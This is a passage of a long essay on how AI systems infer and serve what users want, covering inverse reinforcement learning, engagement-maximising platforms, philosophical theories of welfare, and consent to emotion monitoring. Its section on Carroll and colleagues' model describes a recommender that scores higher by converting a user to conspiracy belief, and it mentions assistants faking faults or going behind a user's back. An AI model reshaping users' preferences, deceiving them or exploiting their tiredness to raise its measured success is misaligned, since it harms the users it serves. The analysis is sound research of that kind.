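Skalse and Abate prove that the difficulty is general. Even with unlimited data on how someone who discounts hyperbolically behaves, we usually cannot infer her reward function precisely enough to predict what she would do if she discounted exponentially. Their proof covers tasks that end after a limited number of steps, in almost any environment. It does not establish that exponential discounting is right, which is a separate question about whether a person's present or later self should decide.

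### Whether emotional signals break the tie

A system that monitors emotions has evidence that an ordinary log lacks. Suppose a camera records the woman grimacing as she puts down her phone at two in the morning. The grimace seems to show that she regrets the evening, which would favour the explanation that she was being short-sighted over the explanation that she was content.

However, a grimace can count as behaviour too. A policy can include a person's expressions as well as her taps on a screen, and the planner then has to turn her wants into both. The contented viewer might grimace because her neck hurts, and the perverse viewer, who gets everything backwards, might grimace when she is pleased. The theorem still applies to this larger record. Treating the grimace as regret requires assuming that such a grimace means regret in her, and recording more grimaces can't establish that.

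Armstrong accepts this and proposes to make the assumption openly. In *Normative assumptions*, a blog post on regret, he considers what follows if we assume that people's expressions of regret are accurate. Simplicity then becomes useful again. If the woman says every morning that she wishes she had gone to bed earlier, she might still be contented with her evenings and consistently wrong in what she says about them. But that would require a planner that works well when she watches and badly when she speaks, which is more complicated than one that treats the two alike. Armstrong judges such an assumption by whether it leads to a good definition of what people want, and does not regard it as true or false.

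He also suggests looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. A racing pulse is harder to fake than a sigh, but somebody has to decide which episodes of regret are genuine, usually by asking people, before anyone can look for their physical signs. The emotion detectors in laboratory studies depend on labels in the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show what looking inside a person could achieve. Alice has a very strong hand, her opponent Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls (matches his bet). She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think from his manner that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, a reader could check her code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.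 Even then, the reader would have to trust that a variable called "card estimate" was named correctly, and the parts of a human brain have no such names.

Emotional signals can therefore help a system that already has a sound assumption about what they mean. How sound that assumption is depends on the signal. If someone says "I wish I had gone to bed" the next morning, to nobody in particular, that is decent evidence of regret. A camera's reading of their face at two in the morning is much weaker evidence, because people often make the same expression when they feel a different emotion or none.

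### How much modest assumptions recover

The most common assumption in the field is that people are noisily rational: they make mistakes, but they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the usual formula, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value to the person:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

In this formula, β measures how reliably a person chooses what she prefers. If β = 1 and a woman prefers bed to another video by 1 unit, she will choose bed about 73 per cent of the time. A program that uses the formula can therefore allow for an occasional late night without inferring that she dislikes sleep.

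The program treats people's consistent mistakes as preferences. If the woman stays up 19 nights out of 20, it infers that she prefers the video by ln 19, or about 2.9 units. The short-sighted viewer's actual preference is the reverse, and each further late night increases the program's confidence in the wrong answer.

More realistic assumptions about human behaviour give better results. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann mention, wrote programs that estimate a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning or hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward function, but the errors shrank as the model improved. Shah and colleagues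 tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them by hand, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

Skalse and Abate think nobody will ever completely remove the ambiguity and the modelling errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A car's distraction warning operates in such a domain, unlike an app that decides what someone should watch at midnight.

### A well-meaning platform that measures engagement

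Social media companies mostly assume that people use a product more because they like it more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, analyse what happens when this is false. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has almost emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

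The platform in the model earns nothing from advertising and aims only to make its users happy. But it cannot observe happiness, so it measures how long people stay. Any harm it does therefore comes from misunderstanding its users rather than from greed. A charity that wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank people's feeds would face the same difficulty if it could observe only their behaviour.

Each user in the model has two sides. An impulsive side reacts to the current item, and a thoughtful side looks ahead and decides whether the visit is worth it. Kleinberg and colleagues treat what the thoughtful side wants as what the user really wants, which is itself a normative assumption. Four quantities describe the user's situation:

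- v is the average value of an item to the thoughtful side while she still wants more.
- W is what she could gain in the same time by doing something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the thoughtful side still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.

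A session has two phases. In the first, the user still gets something out of the content. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings her a net gain of v − W. In the second phase she has had enough but carries on for as long as each item hooks her. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Adding the phases together gives the expected session length and the expected utility, which is how much good the session does her:

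session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the thoughtful side does not open the app at all, and both figures are zero.

Now let W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9, and suppose that the platform gradually makes its content more moreish while everything else stays the same:

| Moreishness (p) | Session length (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
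| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

Session length doubles while the user's utility falls from 10 to zero. At each step, the platform's tests show longer sessions. The platform takes this as proof that people are happier and adopts the change. The process ends at p = 10/11, when the user would be just as well off without the app. If the platform goes any further, she quits, and engagement drops from its peak to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

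The platform could also have reached 20 items by improving its content. If p stays at 0 and the content stays interesting for longer, raising q to 0.95, the average session is again 20 items, but its utility is 20. Session length alone cannot show which change occurred.

Moreishness can benefit users, since content that grabs people may also be worth more to them. Suppose that an item's value, v, rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 2 + p. The user is then best off at p ≈ 0.68, with sessions of about 12 items and a utility of about 14.7, compared with 10 if the content is not moreish at all. A platform that maximises engagement goes further, to p ≈ 0.95, where sessions reach nearly 30 items and the user's utility falls to zero.

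Engagement can also mislead when users are not acting on impulse. A series of instructional videos may keep a man watching for an hour when a single short one would have told him how to fix his tap. In the model, raising q to 0.95 and lowering v to 1.4 gives sessions of 20 items with a utility of 8, even when p is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than some other content on offer, it is either more moreish or holds her for longer with less valuable items. They also show that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

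A platform can look for other evidence of which situation it is in. It could ask people how long they had wanted to stay. If they wanted 10 items and watched 14, the extra 4 imply that p/(1 − p) = 4, so p = 0.8. It could check whether fewer people open the app while those who do stay longer, which would suggest that the content is moreish but not very valuable. It could also insert breaks, since a user who is still enjoying herself will carry on after a pause, while one who was only hooked gets a chance to leave. Interpreting all these results requires assumptions, such as that a pause returns control to the user's thoughtful side. The platform also should not simply minimise unwanted use, because people who never open the app have none.

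The model shows how a well-meaning platform can harm its users, but not how often real platforms do. It leaves out habits that build up over time. It also assumes that people correctly predict how much they will benefit from a visit and stay away if they won't benefit. Someone who repeatedly expects a pleasant ten minutes but loses the whole evening could go on using the app well after it had started doing them more harm than good.

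### What people say they want

When behaviour is ambiguous, a platform could ask people what they want. Two 2026 studies compared people's answers with what they did when reading news, and both found the answers useful but incomplete.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, analysed six months of records from a mobile news app. For the 698 users whose records allowed it, Park compared the topics they had chosen in their profiles with the articles they opened. For 77 per cent of these users, the topic they clicked on most was among their chosen topics. But the figure was still 62 per cent when Park randomly swapped the lists of chosen topics between users, because many people choose the same popular topics.

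Park also compared the topics each user chose with the three that user clicked on most, dividing the number of topics in both sets by the number in at least one. A user who chose five topics, including two of their three most clicked, would score 2/6, or 0.33. The average was 0.23, against 0.16 for the shuffled lists. Part of the mismatch comes from users with few clicks, since the average rose to 0.31 among those with at least ten.

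About 65 per cent of the clicks came from the app's headline sections, so people may have opened many articles because of where the app put them or because something important had happened that day. A click also does not show whether the person read the article. The records therefore do not establish that people don't know what they want, or that they claim to like worthier news than they read. Park warns platforms against using clicks alone as a measure of preference, but describes stated preferences as incomplete too. They capture a person's general orientation better than the range of things she reads from day to day.

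*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports an experiment and interviews with 20 young Americans. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but they had not clearly engaged more with such posts in the first task. One participant recalled liking a single post about a conspiracy theory and then being shown many similar ones.

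This study cannot show how common the gap is. The researchers wanted to know how people explain it, so they selected participants who had engaged with low-quality news but given it at most one coin, and excluded four people who did not show the gap. Giving coins was also an easy way to look responsible, because participants did not have to read the posts they gave coins to.

Kim and colleagues had the participants build a news feed for an invented person rather than for themselves, so that they would be less tempted to try to make a good impression. Most put accuracy and a balance of views first, and their feeds resembled a ranking by popularity even less than random selections did. But four of the 20 produced something close to the popularity ranking. Two of them did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would about how to keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed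 but did not know which news sources were reliable. Their selections did not reflect what they wanted, so taking those selections at face value would also have been a mistake.

Some participants doubted that people always have a preference. One said that many users "don't have a strong preference", and another said that "some days they might be feeling liberal, other days something else". Kim and colleagues infer that a feed based on stated preferences would have to update constantly or repeatedly prompt users for their preferences.

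## Which preferences count as a person's interest

Even if an assistant overcame all these difficulties and could identify exactly what its user wanted, and how strongly, it would still have to choose which desires to serve. The woman writing at one in the morning wants to keep talking, wishes she didn't want to, and will regret it tomorrow. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways of choosing, and under most of them only some of a person's desires determine what is good for her.

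### Present desires

On the simplest view, a person benefits from getting what she wants now. This view leaves her in charge of her own life, and for many requests an assistant needs nothing more. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models trained on average preferences often suit nobody. If one person wants a short definition of a technical term and another wants a long explanation with examples, neither is mistaken, and a medium-length answer may disappoint both.

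Present desires are a worse guide to a person's interests when they rest on false beliefs or inexperience. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. He also imagines that he has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, although he would love it. An assistant that acted only on present desires would help the woman marry and would never suggest that Sobel try pineapple.

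### Desires about desires

Present desires also conflict, and in 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to rank them, based on people's desires about their own desires. For example, a student who feels like watching videos may want to want to concentrate on her work, as an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout puts it. Frankfurt was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a certain desire to move her to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand it, but this is not a second-order volition, because he does not want the craving to make him take the drug.

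Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, but also wants not to take it, and wants this second desire to prevail. A wanton addict has the same two desires but doesn't care which one prevails. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of teaching notes, quotes Frankfurt as saying that a wanton "does not care about his will".

Frankfurt was explaining free will and what makes someone a person, not offering a theory of what is good for people. But his account suggests that an assistant should support whichever desire the user herself sides with. If the woman wishes she could put the phone down, the assistant should help her do that. This rule explains why a dealer who delivers to an unwilling addict isn't helping him, without imposing anyone else's values on the addict.

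A harder example is a young woman with anorexia who is hungry but wants not to act on her hunger. An app that helped her skip meals would serve her interest under Frankfurt's ranking. Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a desire should have more authority merely because it is about another desire. The woman could have a third desire about the second, and so on without end. Second-order desires can come from illness, advertising or a contemptuous parent, just as first-order ones can. Frankfurt's ranking also can't identify the interest of a user who, like the wanton addict, has no view on which of her desires she should act on.

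### What a fully informed self would want

Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, starts from ignorance. In an essay of 1986, which Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, reprinted, he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines a second version of him, Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, history and surroundings, can picture it all vividly and reasons without error. Railton's definition is roughly this:

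Something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person, imagining being in the actual person's place, would want the actual person to want it.

Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he were in Lonnie's condition, since Lonnie-Plus himself is not thirsty. The answer is clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus takes into account how little Lonnie likes them, because Lonnie's tastes are among the facts. In Railton's view, these facts about Lonnie and his situation make clear fluids good for him, and the imagined adviser only helps us see which facts matter.

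The woman's adviser would know that she has to drive at six, how lonely she would feel if the conversation stopped now, and whether such conversations usually leave her feeling better. The adviser might want her to talk for another ten minutes and then sleep. This is more sensible than either giving her what she wants or sending her to bed, but it depends on facts that no assistant has.

Railton thinks that people partly discover such facts by trial and error. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and feels better. After a few more trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton adds that this kind of learning is less reliable when an act is less directly linked to its results. It seems poorly suited to late-night app use, because the pleasure comes within seconds and the tiredness comes the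 next day, when it could have other causes.

Connie Rosati made two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. The first is that a person may not care what her ideal adviser, an idealised version of herself, wants. Suppose a woman hurts her friends by listing their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. If the woman has no empathy, her adviser's wishes may mean as little to her as a chocolate lover's recommendations mean to someone who hates chocolate. Railton would reply that when people become vividly convinced that they would not want something if they knew more, they usually take this as a reason against it. He admits that this is a fact about psychology and that logic does not require it. Norlin also regards the question as empirical.

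Rosati's second objection is that the adviser may be impossible. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and one of resolute obtuseness is choosing what kind of person to become. To appreciate both lives from the inside, an adviser would have to change her character so completely between them that she would have none left on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine.

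Sobel had made a related argument in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and the blog post *Against utilitarianism* outlines its structure. In this argument, the adviser learns about each possible life by living it. If she remembers her earlier lives, she can't experience village life after Paris as someone who never left the village does. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may reach a different verdict in each one and then need a rule for combining them. One defender, Stephen Campbell, answers that the ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise, just as people can roughly rank ice cream flavours. A reader of the post suggests that where informed selves disagree, neither life is better than the other.

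These objections matter most for choices between whole ways of living, and an assistant's choice at one in the morning is much smaller. Norlin points out that they also don't apply to more modest theories, such as one based on what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. A considered preference, meaning what someone would want after reflecting with relevant information and without pressure, is similarly modest. Unlike what an all-knowing version of the woman would want, an assistant can often find it out by asking her on a quiet afternoon how she would like it to behave late at night.

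The philosopher David Enoch doubts that anyone who bases a person's good on her desires is entitled to improve those desires first. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If whatever time it showed were correct, a flat battery would not matter. Enoch argues that correcting desires likewise makes sense only if they are supposed to detect what is already good, in which case desire is not what makes it good. Sobel answers with the example of a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The testers cleanse her palate and vary the order of the flavours so that she knows what each one is really like, without assuming that there is a correct favourite for her to discover. In Sobel's theory, information likewise ensures that a person's desire is for the actual option and not for a false picture of it.

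### The dispute over a hidden rational self

Many behavioural economists also correct people's choices before treating those choices as evidence of what is good for the chooser. They assume that a person has stable, consistent preferences, that biases distort her choices, and that an adviser can recover the preferences by subtracting the biases. In their engagement model, Kleinberg and colleagues similarly equate a user's good with what her thoughtful side wants.

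Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in 2016. They called it preference purification, and said that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. For example, a cafeteria customer might choose cake when cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when fruit is at the front. Economists tend to call this an error, because the position of the food should not matter. The three imagine someone with this customer's feelings and tastes but unlimited knowledge, attention, self-control and powers of reasoning. Even this person might not always choose the same dessert, because the sight of cake close by may simply make her feel like cake. In that case she has made no mistake in reasoning, and removing the supposed bias does not reveal a stable preference for cake or fruit.

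Their argument allows that people make mistakes. If the customer believes the cake contains no nuts and it does, she has misunderstood what she is choosing, whether or not she has a hidden rational self. But the argument does show that inconsistent choices are not enough to prove an error. The woman who chooses at four in the afternoon to stop at midnight, and chooses at midnight to continue, may be weak-willed at midnight, or she may have forgotten in the afternoon how empty the flat feels at night. A designer who calls the afternoon choice her true preference needs a better reason than that it looks more sensible.

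B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had proposed in 2009 to manage without a hidden self. They describe each choice by the options available and the circumstances, such as the time of day or the order in which the options appear. The circumstances affect what someone chooses but are not part of what she gets. They then define a ranking directly from choices:

x is unambiguously better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is also available, whatever the circumstances.

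The cake ranks above the cold soup if the customer never takes the soup when cake is available. If she sometimes takes the cake and sometimes the fruit when both are available, neither ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, so any finite menu has at least one option that no other option ranks above.

The method accurately records conflicts between a person's choices, but it gives little guidance in the cases where an assistant most needs it. It doesn't rank stopping at midnight against carrying on, because the woman has chosen each over the other. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options, for example if she thought a forty-minute video lasted two minutes. Discarding the choices she makes when tired would give a clearer ranking. But tiredness need not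 cause any misunderstanding, so someone would first have to decide that her rested choices count for more, and the method was meant to avoid such decisions.

### Wants that fit poor options

Even a calm, informed and consistent preference can be a poor guide to a person's interest if she has come not to want something because she cannot have it. The philosopher Jon Elster studied such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this change, which the fox doesn't notice, from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. It also differs from learning, because the fox would probably want the grapes again if the branch dropped, while someone who had tried grapes and disliked them would still refuse.

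In 2001, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about Jayamma, a woman in the Indian state of Kerala who spent much of her life carrying bricks at a kiln. Women at the kiln did heavier work than men for less pay and were not promoted. Jayamma did not complain, because she accepted this as the way things were. If she had told her employer that she was content with her wages, she would have been sincere, but her answer would have been very weak evidence that the wages were fair or good for her.

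A lonely man could adapt in a similar way. After several years with few visitors, he might stop hoping for company and want only an hour with a chatbot each evening. An emotion detector might correctly classify him as content. Better information would not necessarily change his mind, because he may have no false beliefs. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that when people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, their new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones.

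Cases like these are the best argument for theories on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The usual candidates are health, friendship, knowledge and pleasure. Nussbaum's list has ten entries, including bodily health, play, and relationships with other people. She calls them capabilities because she wants people to have real opportunities for these things without being forced to take them. A person who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting has the option to eat. By this standard, the chatbot does not wrong the man by keeping him company. It harms him if it makes human company harder for him to find, and it could help him by mentioning the chess club that meets nearby.

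The main objection is that such a list can have nothing to do with the person it is supposed to benefit. A contented hermit may have tried friendship and found it tiresome. Insisting that he would be better off with friends seems to describe a good life for somebody else. The philosopher L. W. Sumner argued that theories of this type cannot explain what makes a life good for the person living it, although Sobel, in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, disputes that Sumner proved this. Somebody also has to write the list, and a company that did so for millions of users would be imposing its own idea of a good life on them.

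Adapting to fewer options isn't always bad. A runner who loses a leg may come to love painting, and few people would tell her that her new wish to paint doesn't count. Elster's example of the falling branch suggests a partial test, which is to make the lost option available again and see whether the old wish returns. A system could show the lonely man some realistic ways of meeting people. If he still doesn't want company, he may prefer solitude, like the hermit, rather than have given up on something he thought he couldn't get, like the fox.

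### Preferences that the system changes

The kiln and the empty flat changed what people wanted without anyone planning it. An AI system can do the same to its users, and its success is then measured by preferences it helped create. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that testing whether a system satisfies people's preferences does not distinguish a system that respects their choices from one that has changed what they want.

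Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of the problem. Engineers ordinarily describe a task by a set of situations s, a set of actions a, and one reward function R that never changes. Carroll and colleagues add θ (theta), the person's state of mind, which covers anything that affects her judgements, including beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ. The system's action can change the state of mind as well as the situation, with a certain probability:

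T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

A system that monitors emotions estimates part of θ. Its actions also affect θ, so besides pleasing its user, it can make her easier to please.

In their main example, Bob uses a service that can show him conspiracy theories or leave them out. One exposure turns him into a believer, and one step without any turns him back. Before his conversion, he gives each step without conspiracies 10 points and each step with them −100. As a believer, he gives −100 to a step without them and 100 to a step with them. Each version of Bob applies his scores to every step, including those that he would live through as the other version. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose scores the system should maximise. Five of them give the following results over three steps if Bob starts as a non-believer:

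| Notion | Whose scores count | No conspiracies | Conspiracies at every step | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Converts him |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Converts him |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step, but the system may not alter how his views develop | 30 | Forbidden | Leaves him alone |
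| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of Bob, each with a veto | 30 for the original Bob | −300 for the original Bob | Leaves him alone |

Under real-time reward, two steps of enthusiasm outweigh Bob's initial horror, although the person living through a moment does seem the right judge of it. Over two steps, one of horror and one of enthusiasm, the system would leave him alone, because converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over a hundred steps, the case for converting him becomes overwhelming. Final reward relies on hindsight, which is often wiser, but it gives the original Bob's preferences no weight and would favour conversion even if there were only one step.

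Initial reward protects Bob only because he starts as a non-believer. If he joined the service as a believer, it would show him conspiracies at every step, and if he lost interest on his own, it would draw him back in. Using initial reward can also make someone miserable. In another example, which the researchers adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet even if poetry brings him no happiness. His assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it, and the assistant keeps encouraging him because he originally wanted to be a poet.

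The last two notions in the table avoid these results by being very cautious. Unambiguous desirability allows a policy π only if every state of mind that the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

EU_θ is the total score the person would expect to give in state of mind θ. In Carroll and colleagues' proposed version, the system then picks a permitted policy that it could not improve for one state of mind without making it worse for another. Like Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, this works well when all the judgements agree but helps little when they conflict.

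Carroll and colleagues show the drawback of caution with a second example that has exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would energise her, or leave her alone. While tired, she does not want nudges. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will resent it. Under the constrained notion and the one that gives every self a veto, the trainer can never nudge her. Real-time and final reward both allow the nudge, just as they allow Bob's conversion. Many people would want to protect Bob and nudge Diana, but no rule based only on the numbers can do both. The researchers do not insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

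The other three notions have similar faults. One uses the judgements the person would have reached without the system, so it doesn't count helping her improve on them as a benefit. Another covers only the next step, which protects Bob but leads a system to choose clickbait, because the reader's disappointment comes later. A third treats the judgements a person makes in one state of mind as correct, but Frankfurt, Railton and their critics disagree about which state that is.

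The model simplifies a good deal. Adding one Bob's −100 to another Bob's 100 assumes that both use the same scale. The original Bob could claim that conversion was worth −1,000 to him, but the believer could then raise his own figure too. What counts as "doing nothing" is also often unclear. If the assistant falls silent while a lonely woman is talking to it, the silence will affect her as surely as a reply would. But the researchers gave the imaginary system perfect knowledge of every preference and how each changes, and it still had no neutral way to choose between them, so more accurate monitoring would not remove the problem.

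### Norms that fit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. Doctors, lawyers and others who help people for a living usually follow the standards of their job rather than try to satisfy their clients' desires as fully as possible. An AI system should likewise follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. It would still learn what each user wants, but as information it needs to do its job well.

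They argue that this is closer to existing practice than it sounds. When companies train chatbots on human ratings, they usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy it. The raters are applying a standard for good answers, even though engineers call the results preferences.

A service's role also provides information that the numbers in the model leave out. If Diana signed up for a personal trainer, some unwelcome encouragement is part of the service, as it would be with a human trainer. Bob went to his service for something to read or watch, and that role doesn't justify turning him into a different person.

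Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch an ideal for a general assistant and leave society to settle the details. In their view, a good assistant does not assume it knows for certain what its user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know the best answer. It can give her values more weight than her latest request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people and might refuse to help her harm them.

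At one in the morning, such an assistant would treat "tired and lonely" as a guess. It could say that it is late, mention the drive at six if she has told it about that, and ask whether she would like to talk a little longer or stop. It would not add a warm question to keep her there, or use her tiredness to sell her a blanket. It also would not fake a technical fault or write to her sister, because a good assistant does not deceive the person it works for or go behind her back. If she is really a nurse on a night shift, she loses only the few seconds it takes to say so. The assistant can do this without knowing which of the rival theories of her interest is true.

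The ideal is less clear if she asked the assistant that afternoon not to let her stay up past midnight, and now tells it to forget that. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later orders it to get her some. A good assistant would surely remind either woman of what she had said. Whether it should obey or refuse depends on how far it may override a choice for someone's own good. The word "assistant" leaves that open, since a coach might hold her to the earlier request and a secretary would not.

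The answer also depends on who defines the role. A company that earns more from longer conversations could call its product a companion who is always there for you, and then claim that keeping the woman up until three is doing the job well. People have their own standards for companions, and most would expect a friend who knew about the drive to mention it. But those standards protect her only if someone outside the company can hold the product to them.

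## When consent to being monitored is valid

Consent often determines what others may do to a person. A dentist may drill a patient's tooth because the patient has agreed to it, and drilling without that agreement would be assault. If the woman writing at one in the morning had agreed to let her assistant infer her moods and act on them, she would have decided part of its role herself. But consent is valid only under certain conditions, and emotion monitoring makes most of them hard to meet.

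### The conditions

Valid consent is agreement that changes what others may do to a person because it is informed, voluntary, competent, specific and revocable.

Consent is informed only if the user understands what the system records, what it infers, who receives the result and what they may do with it. A notice that an app uses the camera "to improve your experience" covers only the first of these. Many employees know that their employer monitors them but not how extensively or for what purpose, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of a Californian bill.

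Consent is voluntary if the person could refuse without unreasonable hardship. Someone who dislikes mood detection in a music app can choose another app. A call-centre worker whose headset analyses her voice may lose her wages if she refuses to wear it.

Competence means being able to understand and weigh the decision when making it, which small children can't do. *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) discusses toys that respond to a child's face and speech, and only a parent can consent to these. Adults can be less competent at some times than at others. At one in the morning the woman is probably competent to order a pizza, but less clearly competent to give permanent permission for mood tracking. The distress that a detector looks for can weaken her consent, so an app for people in crisis should ask for consent before a crisis.

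Consent also covers only the purpose it was given for. A driver who accepts a gaze camera that warns her of danger has not agreed to let her insurer see how often she looked away. She must also be able to withdraw her consent. Covering the camera stops the recording, but the company may still hold a profile of her, or may have trained a model on her data, whose influence it cannot easily remove.

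### Whether anyone can agree to an unforeseen inference

A sceptic can argue that users never meet the first condition, however carefully a company writes its notice:

1. A person can agree only to what she can foresee.
2. When a system collects a signal, she cannot foresee what it will infer from that signal.
3. So when she agrees to the collection, she does not agree to the inference.

There is good evidence for the second premise. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her write an email requesting sick leave. From this the model can infer her position at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health. The paper also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that people struggle to predict what a model can infer from a text and to reword the text to prevent the inference. Delay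 adds to the problem, because a company that keeps a voice recording of a shopping list could screen it for depression years later, a use that neither the speaker nor the company had in mind at the time.

The first premise is too strong. People agree to blind dates and surprise holidays, and a patient can agree to exploratory surgery without knowing what the surgeon will find. In each case, the person knows roughly what may and may not happen. A more plausible premise is that she must understand the limits on the outcome. If she does, her agreement to the data collection also covers inferences within those limits. A car maker's promise to detect only whether she is looking at the road sets narrow, clear limits, while a company's promise to "improve its services" sets hardly any.

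Medical research offers a test of the argument, because many studies rely on broad consent. Someone who donates blood to a biobank, a store of samples and health records, agrees to studies that nobody has designed yet. Defenders of broad consent usually require that the biobank keep to a stated field such as health research, that an ethics committee approve each study, and that donors be free to withdraw. If broad consent given on these terms is valid, people don't have to foresee each inference drawn from their data for their consent to count.

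However, biobanks differ from mood-reading assistants in two important ways. A biobank's committee considers new uses on behalf of donors, who could not have foreseen them. Biobank researchers also usually look for patterns across thousands of donors and do nothing to any particular one, whereas an assistant draws conclusions about one user and may act on them within seconds. The comparison therefore supports broad consent to emotion monitoring only if someone outside the company approves new uses. A privacy policy that the company writes, interprets and amends does not meet this condition.

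Another response is to ask for consent again at each use. The assistant might say, "You sound low tonight. Should I take that into account?" The user then knows what she is agreeing to. But the assistant had to make the inference before it could ask, so she can decide only whether it uses, keeps or shares the inference. Some people would rather not hear the inference at all, for instance if their messages suggest that their marriage is failing.

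Constant questions would also wear people out. An assistant that asked permission for 20 inferences a day would ask 7,300 questions a year, which would take about ten hours to answer at five seconds each. Most users would soon agree without reading. Monteiro and colleagues warn of the same burden if people have to approve every action a third party's agent takes. A workable compromise might be to ask once about each kind of inference and again when its purpose or recipient changes.

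### Which inferences users accept

Monteiro and colleagues also tested how people react when they see what a model can infer about them. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, aged 18 to 54, and built a tool that analysed each participant's exported chat history. The tool extracted facts from the messages, then inferred things the person had not stated, in six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. For each category, participants picked one inference that stood out, and the tool added the one it rated most sensitive among the rest. One inference was missing, which left 215 for them to rate.

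The 18 participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 3.97 out of 5, and they judged 77 per cent of the inferences accurate. But 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman, when she read that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the inference but had not expected the system to draw it from her earlier conversations.

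People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprising. Average comfort was 3.17 for the unsurprising ones and 1.74 for the surprising ones. This fits the sceptic's emphasis on foresight, although the two groups contained only 12 and 23 inferences. Comfort is also different from consent, since a person can be comfortable with something she never agreed to.

The participants' comfort also depended on who would use an inference and for what:

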